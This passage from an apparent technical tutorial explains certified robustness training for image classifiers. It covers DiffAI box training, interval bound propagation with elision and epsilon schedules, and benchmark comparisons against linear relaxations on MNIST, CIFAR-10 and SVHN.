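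In the example network, the cross-entropy is 0.73. The logit box gives violations of 0.70 for class 1 and 0.65 for class 2, so v = 0.70, and softplus(0.70) is about 1.10. With a weight of 0.1 on the softplus term, the total is 0.73 + 0.11, or about 0.84. The total is 0.80 with zBox, where v is 0.05, and 0.82 with zDiag, where v is 0.30.

Softplus is useful because v has no lower limit. If training minimised v directly, an input with a violation of −100 would offset twenty unverified inputs with violations of 5 each. The optimiser could also keep lowering v for verified inputs by scaling up the last layer, without verifying any more inputs. Softplus can't go below zero, and it flattens out once an input is safely verified. Its slope is 0.67 at v = 0.70 but only 0.05 at v = −3. Around v = 0 the slope is about a half, so training continues to widen margins that are barely positive.

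The total loss can be lower than the worst-case cross-entropy. In the example, the loss is 0.84 and the true worst case is 0.87. The theorem applies to the abstract part of the loss before it is multiplied by 0.1, where the bound of 1.10 exceeds the true maximum of 0.64. This doesn't weaken the guarantee for a trained network, because that guarantee comes from running a verifier after training.

Because v is a maximum over the wrong classes, the abstract part sends a gradient through only one of them at each step. In the example, that is class 1, even though class 2 is nearly as bad. Cross-entropy on the interval bounds, as in the IBP calculation above, would send gradients through both.

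### What training with boxes achieved

Although DiffAI can train with any of these domains, most of its success came from the simplest. Mirman and colleagues timed ConvSuper on CIFAR-10, where it has about 124,000 units and 16 million weights:

| Training | Time per epoch |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23 seconds |
| Box | 74 seconds |
| PGD, with five steps | 149 seconds |

Box training took about half as long as PGD training. The talk compared these times with figures from earlier papers, in which a newer version of Wong and Kolter's method took 466 seconds per epoch for a network with about 62,000 units and 1,685 seconds for a residual network with about 107,000. Those experiments ran on other hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable, but the DiffAI network was larger than both. The talk also gave box training times of 93 and 142 seconds per epoch for two networks with about 500,000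 units, but no verified errors for them.

Zonotopes cost much more. Checking 2,000 images on ConvSuper took 0.09 seconds with boxes and 40 seconds with hSwitch. But a verifier only needs to run once, after training, so it can afford a more precise domain than the training loop. Mirman and colleagues trained with boxes and verified with hSwitch. They evaluated each network on 500 test samples. For ConvSuper on MNIST at ε = 0.1, the results were:

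| Training | Standard error | PGD error | Verified error (hSwitch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 2.4% | 97.2% |
| PGD | 1.2% | 1.6% | 88.8% |
| Box | 1.0% | 2.8% | 3.6% |

When they verified the box-trained network with boxes instead of hSwitch, its verified error was 11.8%, so hSwitch verified 41 more of the 500 samples than boxes did. The PGD-trained network had a verified error of 88.8% even with hSwitch, so most of the improvement came from training.

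With only 500 samples, small differences in this table mean little. The gap between standard error rates of 1.6% and 1.0% is three images, so there is no reason to think that box training made the network more accurate. A verified error of 3.6% is 18 images, and the rate for MNIST as a whole could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 6%. The drop in verified error from 88.8% to 3.6%, however, is far too large to be chance.

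The PGD errors are also hard to interpret. The attack had only five steps and caused errors on 2.4% of samples for the ordinary network, compared with more than 80% for Wong and Kolter's ordinary network at the same radius. The networks differ, but a gap this large suggests the attack was weak.

Later in 2018, Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on networks trained with a system based on DiffAI, using the first 100 test images of each dataset. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, they verified 97% of the images for ConvSuper, close to the 96.4% that Mirman and colleagues verified with hSwitch. Verification took an average of 133 seconds per image. For ConvBig, a smaller convolutional network, they verified 97% at ε = 0.1, 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, they verified 50% for a version of ConvBig at ε = 0.006, which is below the 2/255 that researchers often use as a small radius. The high figures for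 MNIST at ε = 0.1 therefore come from an easy combination of dataset and radius.

The original proofs did not account for rounding errors, and Mirman and colleagues listed protection against them as work in progress in their talk. DeepZ also closes this gap, using directed rounding, as Sunaga had proposed sixty years earlier.

### When box training failed

Training with boxes did not always work. Mirman and colleagues trained a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of ten kinds of clothing, shoes and bags, with ε = 0.1:

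| Training | Total training time | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 119 seconds | 5.4% |
| Box | 608 seconds | 91.4% |
| hSmooth | 4,316 seconds | 15.6% |

The box-trained network did no better than guessing, which gives an error of about 90% with ten classes. Training with hSmooth took seven times as long but produced a working classifier. Its verified error, measured with zSwitch, was still 79.0%.

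Mirman and colleagues concluded that more precise domains can be worth the extra time. In the talk they described hSmooth as slow but reliable, and also said that failures like this one were very rare with boxes. A single failed network shows that boxes can fail, but not whether imprecision is the reason. The cause might equally be the learning rate, the initial weights, or training at the full radius before the network has learned anything.

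Later experiments count against precision as the explanation. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same networks with boxes and with hBox, and verified each with the domain they had used in training. They used ε = 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 8/255 for SVHN and CIFAR-10. The verified errors were:

| Dataset and network | Box | hBox |
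|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 26.0% | 43.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 13.2% | 16.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 59.6% | 60.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 48.0% | 52.9% |
| SVHN, convolutional | 71.1% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 71.0% | 80.0% |

Boxes did better in all six cases, although their lead on the fully connected Fashion-MNIST network was small. That network also trained without collapsing at three times the radius that Mirman and colleagues had used. So neither the dataset nor the fully connected design makes box training fail.

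The result is surprising because hBox is strictly tighter than the box. For any fixed weights, hBox verifies every input that boxes verify, and perhaps more. The best possible weights for hBox must therefore be at least as good as the best for boxes. If training with hBox gives worse results, gradient descent must be failing to find those weights.

Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to jumps in the loss. When a ReLU changes from unstable to always on, hBox switches from a plain range to an exact copy of the input, and the bounds jump. zBox makes the same switch, so the example network can show the effect. If h2 has an extra bias w, its input is x1 − x2 + w. While the unit is unstable, the bound on the margin over class 2 is −0.05 − w, which falls to −0.25 as w approaches 0.2. At w = 0.2 the unit becomes stable and the bound jumps to 0.15, although the network's true margins change smoothly.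 Below the jump, lowering w raises the bound, so gradient descent moves w away from the region with the better bound.

Plain boxes have no such jumps, because both ends of each interval change continuously with the weights. On a five-layer MNIST network, Jovanović and colleagues found that the loss for hBox jumped most at the start of training, when many units were switching between stable and unstable, and less later, as fewer units switched.

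They did not test hSmooth, whose average was designed to change gradually, so their results don't directly contradict the Fashion-MNIST experiment. A continuous loss isn't enough either. DeepZ's rule has no jumps, but training with it gave a verified error of 30.2% on the convolutional MNIST network, compared with 13.2% for boxes. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to the slope u/(u − l), which depends on the weights. After several layers, the bound becomes a complicated ratio of polynomials, which box bounds don't contain, and it has many local optima where gradient descent can get stuck.

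Later work offers some support for the original lesson. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) reports that smoothing the loss with random noise made tight relaxations useful in training and, in many settings, gave better results than the leading methods on the same network architecture. Precision can therefore help when the optimiser can handle the resulting loss. However, interval (box) bounds are still at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods for certified training, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

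## What did Gowal and colleagues change to make plain interval bounds train well?

The interval bounds that Gowal and colleagues used at DeepMind in 2018 were not new, since DiffAI had already trained networks on boxes. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the simplest verifier in the method of Dvijotham and colleagues computes the same bounds. Several of the same researchers had published that method a few months earlier.

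Gowal and colleagues changed the loss and the training procedure. They merged the last layer with the margins, replaced DiffAI's softplus loss with cross-entropy, and raised the radius ε slowly from zero during training. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, likewise credit Mirman and colleagues with first training a certifiably robust network with interval bounds, and Gowal and colleagues with making the approach more effective.

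### Merging the last layer with the margins

Part of the looseness in the example network came from bounding each logit separately before subtracting. Elision avoids this by merging the last layer with the subtraction.

The last layer gives class j the logit wⱼ·h + bⱼ, where h holds the values of the last hidden layer and wⱼ the weights of class j. The margin of the true class y over class j is therefore

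mⱼ = (w_y − wⱼ)·h + b_y − bⱼ

This is an affine function of h, so the interval rule for affine layers applies to it directly. If h lies in a box with centre μ and radius r, then

mⱼ ≥ (w_y − wⱼ)·μ + b_y − bⱼ − |w_y − wⱼ|·r

Bounding the logits first and then subtracting gives the same formula with |w_y| + |wⱼ| in place of |w_y − wⱼ|. Elision can never make the bound looser, because |a − b| is at most |a| + |b| for any two numbers. If a hidden unit of radius r has weights a and b in the two logits, elision raises the margin bound by 2·min(|a|, |b|)·r when the weights have the same sign and leaves it unchanged when they have opposite signs.

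In the example network, the weights on (h1, h2) are (1, 1) for the true class, (1, −1) for class 1 and (0, 2) for class 2. The hidden radii are 0.4 and 0.3. The true class and class 1 both give h1 a weight of 1, so h1 cancels out of their margin and the bound on it rises by 0.8. The true class and class 2 both give h2 a positive weight, which raises the bound on their margin by 0.6.

| Margin | Without elision | With elision | True minimum |
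|---|---|---|---|
| Over class 1 | −0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Over class 2 | −0.65 | −0.05 | 0.35 |

The bound for class 1 is now exact. The bound for class 2 is still too low, because it combines h1 = 0.6, which requires x1 = 0.4, with h2 = 0.6, which requires x1 = 0.8. That error arises in the hidden layer, which elision doesn't change. On this small network, a plain box with elision happens to give the same two bounds as DiffAI's zBox, without storing any error terms. The bounds still can't prove the input robust at ε = 0.2, but they now do so for every ε below 0.1875, which is three times the limit without elision and half the true limit.

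Elision adds very little computation. The differences w_y − wⱼ vary with each image's true class, but the last layer has only one row of weights per class.

### Cross-entropy on the worst-case logits

The bounds must then become a loss. Gowal and colleagues build a set of worst-case logits, in which the true class is at its lower bound and every other class is at its upper bound:

ẑ_y = lower bound of z_y,  ẑⱼ = upper bound of zⱼ for every other class j

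They then apply ordinary cross-entropy to ẑ. In the example network the worst-case logits are 0.7, 1.4 and 1.35.

Elision gives no separate logit bounds to put into the loss. But cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, so the true class's logit can be set to 0 and every other class's logit to minus its margin bound, which gives 0, −0.10 and 0.05 in the example. Zhang and colleagues write the loss in this form and credit Wong and Kolter with showing that it bounds the worst-case cross-entropy.

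| Loss for the example network | Value |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.73 |
| True worst case at ε = 0.2 | 0.87 |
| Interval bound with elision | 1.08 |
| Interval bound without elision | 1.60 |

Elision removes about 70% of the amount by which the interval bound exceeds the true worst case.

DiffAI applied softplus to the largest margin violation v instead. The two losses are close relatives. If mⱼ now stands for the lower bound on each margin, they are

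softplus(v) = log(1 + maxⱼ exp(−mⱼ))

cross-entropy(ẑ) = log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ))

With two classes they are identical. With ten, the cross-entropy is larger by up to log 9, or about 2.2, and the difference is greatest when all nine wrong classes have equal worst-case scores.

The gradients also differ. In the example with elision, softplus has a slope of 0.51 for the class 2 bound and 0 for class 1, while cross-entropy has slopes of 0.36 and 0.31. An input counts as verified only when every margin bound is positive, so a step that raises one bound while lowering another may not help verify it. This plausibly explains why cross-entropy trains better, though Gowal and colleagues tested only whether it does, not why.

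### The full objective

The training loss mixes the ordinary cross-entropy with the worst-case one:

L = κ·cross-entropy(z) + (1 − κ)·cross-entropy(ẑ(ε))

Here z contains the logits at the unperturbed input, and κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the ordinary loss. The network trains only on the ordinary loss when κ = 1 and only on the bound when κ = 0. For the example network, κ = 1/2 gives a loss of (0.73 + 1.08)/2, or about 0.91.

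The ordinary loss term protects accuracy on unperturbed images. A network can always tighten its bounds by responding less to its input, and the ordinary term penalises the network if it then stops telling the classes apart. The worst-case term penalises this too, but when the bounds are very loose, that term depends almost entirely on their width.

Gowal and colleagues gave the bound much more weight than the 0.1 it had in DiffAI's loss. At κ = 1/2 the ordinary loss and the bound have equal weight, and at κ = 0 only the bound is left. In an early version of their paper, they recommended a final κ of 1/2 and said that this value had not been tuned much. For the final version, they trained with κ ending at 0 and with κ ending at 1/2, and reported the better result.

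### Raising the radius step by step

Neither ε nor κ is constant during training. After a warm-up period, both change linearly over a period called the ramp. If s is the fraction of the ramp that has passed, from 0 at its start to 1 at its end, then

ε = s·ε_train

κ = 1 − s·(1 − κ_final)

On MNIST the procedure runs as follows:

- For the first 2,000 steps, ε is 0 and κ is 1, so the network trains in the ordinary way.
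- Over the next 10,000 steps, ε rises to ε_train while κ falls to its final value.
- For the remaining 48,000 steps, both stay fixed. The learning rate, which starts at 0.001, falls by a factor of ten at step 15,000 and again at step 25,000.

The next table shows how this changes the loss of the example network, with ε_train = 0.2, a final κ of 1/2, and weights that stay as they are:

| Step | ε | κ | Worst-case loss | Total loss |
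|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 7,000 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| 12,000 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 0.91 |

At ε = 0 the box is a single point, so the worst-case logits equal the ordinary ones and κ has no effect until ε grows. During training, the weights adapt as ε grows, so training at each slightly larger radius starts from weights that already suit the previous one.

CIFAR-10 needed a much longer schedule:

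| Setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Total steps | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Images per step | 100 | 1,600 |
| Passes through the data | 100 | 3,200 |
| Warm-up | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps |
| Ramp | 10,000 steps | 50,000 steps |
| Learning rate cuts | steps 15,000 and 25,000 | steps 60,000 and 90,000 |
| Changes to training images | none | random shifts and flips |
| Hardware | one Nvidia V100 graphics card | 32 cores of Google's tensor processing units |

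The ramp takes up a sixth of training on MNIST and half of it on CIFAR-10. On both datasets the learning rate stays at its initial value until the ramp ends, so the network can still change quickly while the radius grows.

The CIFAR-10 run processes 160 million images, counting repeats. Each IBP step takes little compute, but a run this long takes a lot. The extra training lowered the verified error at ε = 8/255. Gowal and colleagues' best result was 67.96%, compared with 71.70% when they trained for 350 passes in batches of 50, about a ninth as much data.

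### Training at a larger radius than the test

Gowal and colleagues found that networks generalised better when the radius at the end of the ramp, ε_train, was larger than the radius at evaluation, ε_test. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN they set ε_train 10% above ε_test, so a network meant for 8/255 trained at 8.8/255. On MNIST they trained at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and chose the best network for each ε_test. The networks with ε_train = 0.2 had the lowest verified error at ε_test = 0.1, and those with ε_train = 0.4 had the lowest at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

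Training makes the margin bounds positive on training images, but the bounds on unseen images are usually somewhat worse. If the network has learned to withstand a larger training radius, some of these weaker bounds will still be positive at the smaller test radius.

The same network can therefore be used at several radii. Ecosyste.ms' *Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, which reproduces the notes to DeepMind's published code, lists an MNIST network trained with ε_train = 0.4. Its verified error, computed with interval bounds alone, is 4.53% at ε_test = 0.2, 8.21% at 0.3 and 15.01% at 0.4. Its standard error is 1.66% in every case because the weights are the same.

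That standard error comes from training at the larger radius. The MNIST network that did best at ε_test = 0.1, trained with ε_train = 0.2, misclassified only 1.06% of unperturbed images. Someone who cares mainly about small perturbations would lose accuracy by training at 0.4.

### Why training fails at the full radius

When Gowal and colleagues trained networks on MNIST at ε = 0.4 without gradually increasing ε to that value, none exceeded 11.35% accuracy. A network that classifies every image as a one would score the same, because 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test images show that digit.

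Gowal and colleagues put this down to intermediate bounds that explode in large networks. Shi and colleagues later worked out how fast. In an affine layer, each output width is a sum of n input widths, weighted by absolute values. Before training, the weights are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, and the next ReLU then cuts off half the width on average. From one layer to the next, the average width changes by a factor of

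(n/2)·E|W|

where E|W| is the average absolute weight.

Standard initial weights keep the size of ordinary values steady from layer to layer. In a sum of n random terms, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the total grows only in proportion to √n, and weights of around 1/√n compensate for that growth. These weights are far too large for interval widths, which are never negative and so add up in proportion to n. For Xavier initialisation, one of the most common choices, Shi and colleagues give the factor by which widths grow at each layer as √n/4, which is 45.25 in one of their fully connected layers, where n = 32,768.

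Gowal and colleagues' largest network, which later papers call DM-large, has five convolutional layers. Each unit in the second to fifth layers has 576 or 1,152 inputs, so the same formula gives factors of 6, 6, 8.5 and 8.5. Starting from Xavier weights, these four layers would together make the intervals about 2,600 times as wide. At ε = 0.4 the input intervals already cover most of the range from black to white, so the bounds on the margins would be off by thousands.

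The worst-case loss would then also be in the thousands, almost all of it from the widths. The quickest way to lower it is to make the network ignore its input. A network that gives all ten classes the same logit for every image is a terrible classifier, but its intervals have zero width and its loss is log 10, about 2.3, which is far below the starting loss.

ReLUs make this state hard to leave. A unit whose input is negative throughout its interval outputs exactly 0, so its output interval has no width. Shi and colleagues observed that IBP training turns units off in this way, more so when the ramp is short. A unit that is always off passes no gradient back, so training can't easily switch it on again. DiffAI's failed Fashion-MNIST network may have collapsed in the same way, though nobody seems to have checked.

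When ε starts at 0, the network first learns to classify. While ε is small, interval widths are roughly proportional to it, so the bound adds only a little to a loss that is already low. The network can then reduce the widths without losing what it has learned. Gowal and colleagues tracked ten training runs of the large network on MNIST. Accuracy under a PGD attack at ε = 0.3 rose as the training ε increased, and it varied little between runs.

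Shi and colleagues regard the long ramp as a slow way of finding good initial weights for training at the full radius. They tested this by choosing better initial weights directly. If the weights follow a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, the factor is exactly 1 and the widths stay constant on average. For a unit with 576 inputs, the average absolute weight is then a sixth of its Xavier value. They also added batch normalisation after every affine layer, which rescales the layer's values to a steady mean and spread. During the ramp, they included extra loss terms to keep the bounds tight and the ReLUs balanced. With these changes, they needed only 160 passes through CIFAR-10, a twentieth of the number above, and reached a verified error of 65.03% at 8/255. They still raised ε gradually, but much faster. Most of the original schedule therefore seems to have compensated for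 initial weights that were not designed for intervals.

Gowal and colleagues call IBP fast and stable, given an appropriate loss and careful tuning. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the first paper, call it unstable and hard to tune, and report that training on the interval bound alone often diverges. Tuning probably explains most of the difference, since the ten similar runs all used a schedule that suited MNIST. For deeper and wider networks, Gowal and colleagues suggested using tighter, slower relaxations early in training, which is close to what CROWN-IBP later did.

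### Which change mattered most?

Gowal and colleagues tested elision and cross-entropy separately in an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. They used MNIST because it is quick to train on, and ε = 0.4 to test the limits of IBP. Their three networks had about 6,000, 35,000 and 176,000 hidden units. They trained each network ten times with every combination of the two changes, replacing cross-entropy with a softplus loss like DiffAI's when they removed it. Every run used the ε schedule. The table gives the median verified error, with the range of the middle half of the runs in brackets.

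| Loss | Elision in training | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | No | 30.09% (28.63–32.03) | 20.24% (19.77–20.66) | 18.32% (17.88–18.55) |
| Softplus | Yes | 26.21% (24.99–28.49) | 19.96% (19.92–20.19) | 18.03% (17.93–18.58) |
| Cross-entropy | No | 25.67% (24.04–26.71) | 18.10% (17.60–18.38) | 16.39% (15.73–17.11) |
| Cross-entropy | Yes | 24.94% (23.10–26.63) | 18.02% (17.61–18.11) | 16.33% (16.00–16.74) |

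All of these errors come from interval bounds with elision, even for networks trained without it. The differences between rows therefore reflect how each change affected the trained weights and exclude the direct benefit of tighter bounds during evaluation.

The ε schedule clearly mattered most, since nothing trained without it. Cross-entropy came second. Without elision, it lowered the error by 4.42 points for the small network and by about 2 points for the medium and large ones. For the medium and large networks, the middle halves of the runs don't overlap, so the improvement is unlikely to be noise.

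The evidence that elision helps training is weaker. With the softplus loss, it helped the small network considerably, with a drop of 3.88 points. With cross-entropy, it lowered the median by 0.73 points for the small network and 0.06 for the large one, much less than the spread between runs. Gowal and colleagues also say that elision tends to make results more consistent. This holds for the medium and large networks, but the small network's spread was slightly wider with elision.

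Gowal and colleagues attribute the shrinking benefit of elision to larger networks having more freedom to find weights that make their bounds tight. A larger network might learn last-layer weights with opposite signs, in which case elision doesn't tighten the bound. Elision is still worth using because it adds almost no computation and always gives a bound at least as tight as the one without it.

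Zhang and colleagues attribute IBP's success to a more precise treatment of the last layer and better training schemes. Judging by these numbers, the training schemes account for nearly all of it. But the ablation covers one easy dataset at one extreme radius, and it didn't vary κ or ε_train. It also compared the schedule only with no schedule, so it doesn't show how long the ramp needs to be.

Network size mattered more than either elision or cross-entropy. With both in place, switching from the small network to the large one cut the verified error from 24.94% to 16.33%. Gowal and colleagues noticed that the first-layer filters of their IBP networks were extremely sparse, with most weights near zero, and concluded that IBP severely limits what a network of a given size can represent. A larger network makes up for some of that loss, and IBP requires little enough computation to train one.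 But bounds explode in larger networks, so these networks depend most on the schedule.

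## How well did interval-trained networks do against tighter methods?

Gowal and colleagues compared IBP with ordinary training, PGD training and Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation, which by then had a faster version. The original version sent a separate vector through the network for every input dimension. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) instead sent about 50 random mixtures of those vectors and used the median size of the results to estimate the sum of absolute values that the bound requires. The computation per training step then grows linearly with the size of the network rather than quadratically. The estimate is only for training, and a verifier can still compute the exact bound afterwards.

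### How the comparison worked

Gowal and colleagues trained three convolutional networks. In their CIFAR-10 versions, the small one has 8,300 hidden units, the medium one 47,000, and the large one 230,000, with 17 million weights. Wong and colleagues had already used the small and medium networks. IBP's best results come from the large network, which the relaxation, its main rival, was too slow to train.

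For each network they measured the standard error, the PGD error with 200 steps and ten random restarts, and the verified error, all on the full test sets. They computed the verified error with a mixed-integer solver, using the ten-minute limit and linear-programming fallback described earlier. They chose this complete verifier because a network trained with one bound is often hard to verify with another, so any incomplete verifier would have favoured networks trained with the same bound. The time limit made little difference on small networks. On one such network trained with the relaxation, the solver ran out of time on 3 of the 10,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.1 and on 58 at ε = 0.3.

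### The scores

In the table, "relaxation, retrained" means networks that Gowal and colleagues trained themselves with the rival method. A dash under verified error means they could not prove an error bound below 100%. A dash under PGD error means there is no published figure.

| Dataset and ε_test | Training | Standard error | PGD error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGD | 0.59% | 1.34% | – |
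| | Relaxation, retrained | 1.08% | 2.89% | 3.01% |
| | IBP | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% |
| | Wong and colleagues, published | 1.08% | – | 3.67% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 0.70% | 3.73% | – |
| | Relaxation, retrained | 13.52% | 26.16% | 26.92% |
| | IBP | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% |
| | Xiao and colleagues, published | 2.67% | 7.95% | 19.32% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 15.54% | 42.01% | – |
| | Relaxation, retrained | 36.01% | 45.11% | 49.96% |
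| | IBP | 29.84% | 45.09% | 49.98% |
| | Wong and colleagues, published | 31.72% | – | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 20.33% | 75.95% | – |
| | Relaxation, retrained | 71.03% | 78.14% | 79.21% |
| | IBP | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% |
| | Wong and colleagues, published | 71.33% | – | 78.22% |
| | Dvijotham and colleagues, published (ε = 0.03) | 51.36% | 67.28% | 73.33% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | PGD | 6.18% | 29.06% | – |
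| | Relaxation, retrained | 18.10% | 32.41% | 37.96% |
| | IBP | 14.82% | 32.46% | 37.60% |
| | Dvijotham and colleagues, published | 16.59% | 33.14% | 37.56% |

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Gowal and colleagues report that IBP reduced verified error from 3.67% to 2.23%. Part of this improvement probably comes from the verifier. Wong and colleagues had verified their network with their own relaxation, and the retrained network, which has the same error on unperturbed images, has a verified error of 3.01% with the solver. Compared with that figure, IBP leads by 0.78 percentage points, or 78 images.

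At ε = 0.3, IBP's lead is much larger, but it is again mostly in verified error. Compared with the network of Xiao and colleagues, which had a verified error of 19.32%, IBP lowered the PGD error by less than two percentage points and the verified error by more than eleven. Xiao and colleagues gave their solver two minutes per image, which was often not enough for larger networks. Their larger network had a lower PGD error, 6.75%, but its verified error on the first 1,000 images was 40.4%. IBP-trained networks stay easy to verify as they get larger. Xiao and colleagues also list a slightly lower verified error than their own for DiffAI, 18.0%, measured on 500 images.

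On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, Gowal and colleagues report a verified error of 67.96%, which later needed correcting, and give 78.22% as the previous best. The 73.33% in their table makes the improvement look smaller, although it was measured at a radius of 0.03, which is only 7.65/255. Dvijotham and colleagues had done better than 73.33%. When they put all the weight on the bound, their verified error fell to 70.79%, but their standard error was 59.38%. With the simplest verifier, which amounts to plain interval bounds, verified error was 72.21%. They had also raised ε gradually over the first half of training. The small IBP network of Gowal and colleagues scored 72.93% at the slightly larger radius of 8/255, so Dvijotham and colleagues had already done about this well with plain intervals a few months earlier. Most of the later improvement came with the large network.

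The SVHN results are a tie, since the difference of 0.04 points is about ten images. The inputs also differed, because Dvijotham and colleagues tested on cropped images.

The CIFAR-10 rows omit DiffAI because its radius was reported on a different scale. Xiao and colleagues list it with a verified error of 64.8% at ε = 0.03, which would beat IBP. But Mirman and colleagues had applied this radius after normalising the images, which stretches the range of pixel values. Gowal and colleagues checked with Mirman's group and found that the radius corresponds to about 2/255 on the original scale. At that radius, even the small IBP network has a lower verified error, 56.43%.

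PGD-trained networks had the lowest PGD error in every setting except CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That exception is weak evidence about PGD training in general, because Mądry and colleagues had reported an error of 52.96% with a different network and a weaker, 20-step attack. The large IBP network had an error of 60.1% under a 20-step attack. Anyone who only wanted resistance to known attacks still had reason to prefer PGD training.

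### Where the tighter bound won

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the best network of Wong and colleagues had a verified error of 46.11%, almost four points below IBP's. The version retrained by Gowal and colleagues scored 49.96%, practically the same as IBP, so using it for the comparison hides the gap. Gowal and colleagues say that their retrained rivals closely match or beat the published results, but this one does not. Wong and colleagues had published 46.59% for the medium network, without using a complete verifier.

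Comparing networks of equal size makes IBP look worse still:

| Network, CIFAR-10 | Relaxation, 2/255 | IBP, 2/255 | Relaxation, 8/255 | IBP, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 52.75% | 56.43% | 79.25% | 72.93% |
| Medium | 46.59% | 54.78% | 83.43% | 72.33% |
| Large | – | 49.98% | – | 67.96% |

Gowal and colleagues describe the relaxation as giving "marginally better feedback" at this radius, but its advantage on the medium network is eight points. IBP came close only with a network that had about five times as many hidden units. That large IBP network did have a slightly lower standard error than the best relaxation network, though, at 29.84% against 31.72%.

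A likely reason is that small perturbations leave most ReLUs stable. The linear relaxation is exact for a stable ReLU, so its bounds lose little when ε is small. Interval bounds discard information about which values occur together, even when every ReLU is stable. In the example network at ε = 0.05, both hidden units are always on. The unperturbed margin over class 2 is 0.75, and the true minimum under perturbation is 0.65. A linear relaxation gives exactly 0.65, while intervals with elision give 0.55, which doubles the apparent effect of the perturbation.

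Wong and colleagues also built cascades, in which each new network trains only on the images that the earlier ones could not certify. A cascade reached a verified error of 36.41% at 2/255, far below any single network. Gowal and colleagues left cascades out as a separate question, which is reasonable because IBP networks could be cascaded too. At 8/255, the single IBP network beat even the cascade's 70.95%.

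### Does the network adapt to the bound?

Interval bounds are hopelessly loose on ordinary networks, so their success needs an explanation. Gowal and colleagues argue that training changes the weights until the loose bound becomes a good one. To test this, they compared the verified error from interval bounds alone with the one from the solver, on the same IBP-trained networks:

| Dataset and ε_test | Interval bounds | Solver | Difference |
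|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% | 0.69 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% | 0.05 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% | 0.16 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% | 5.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% | 0.48 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% | 1.75 |

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a solver with ten minutes per image verified only 16 more images out of 10,000 than interval bounds computed in two forward passes. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it verified 590 more. The gap is largest at the smallest radius on each dataset. When ε is small, loose bounds add little to the training loss, so training does less to tighten them. IBP's 49.98% therefore depends a good deal on the solver. If each method had to rely on the bound it was trained with, the relaxation would lead by almost ten points at 2/255.

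The test counts how often two verifiers give the same result, and a bound can be quite loose without changing that result if the margin is large. The solver also has a time limit, so its figure is not always the true error. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the true error is between 6.12% and 8.05%.

Gowal and colleagues illustrate the adaptation with a toy problem. They drew 13 random points in a square, labelled five of them positive, and trained a network with three hidden layers of 100 units. They then densely sampled the allowed inputs around one positive point and plotted the two logits for each. The resulting shape is the adversarial polytope, the set of outputs an attacker can reach. The interval box is far larger than this shape at the start of training but fits it much more closely by the end. The plot covers only a single point, so it proves nothing about image classifiers.

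The example network can show what such an adaptation costs. In h2, the weight on x2 is −1. If it changes to −1.5, interval bounds with elision prove the input robust at ε = 0.2, which they could not do before:

| Quantity | Weight −1 | Weight −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound on the margin over class 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Interval bound on the margin over class 2 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Interval bound on the worst-case loss | 1.08 | 1.05 |
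| True worst-case loss | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary loss | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The network was already robust at this input, and the change makes that robustness provable. It also makes the true worst case slightly worse and reduces the unperturbed margin over class 1 from 0.5 to 0.1. Gradient descent would move the weight in this direction with κ = 0, but not with κ = 1/2, because the total loss would then rise from 0.91 to 0.94.

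### What the speed was worth

At the speeds given earlier for the small MNIST network, 100 passes through the data take about six minutes with IBP and more than three hours with the relaxation. This difference matters more for larger networks. On their own hardware, Wong and colleagues needed 74 seconds per pass for their small MNIST network, 667 seconds for the one that Gowal and colleagues call medium, and 2,174 seconds for a residual network.

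This speed allowed IBP to train larger networks for longer. In the size table above, going from the small network to the large one improved results by five points at 8/255 and by more than six at 2/255. The per-pass figures don't reflect the 3,200 passes through the data used to train the CIFAR-10 networks, or the time the solver takes after training. Skipping the solver and using the interval result loses almost nothing on MNIST at the larger radii, but a considerable amount on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

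### The price in accuracy

The IBP network trained on CIFAR-10 for a radius of 8/255 misclassifies 50.51% of unperturbed images, compared with 16.66% for an ordinarily trained network. About two thirds of the images the IBP network classifies correctly are also verified, which is 32% of the test set. The ordinary network classifies no images correctly under attack at this radius.

| Dataset and ε_test | Standard error, ordinary training | Standard error, IBP |
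|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.65% | 1.06% |
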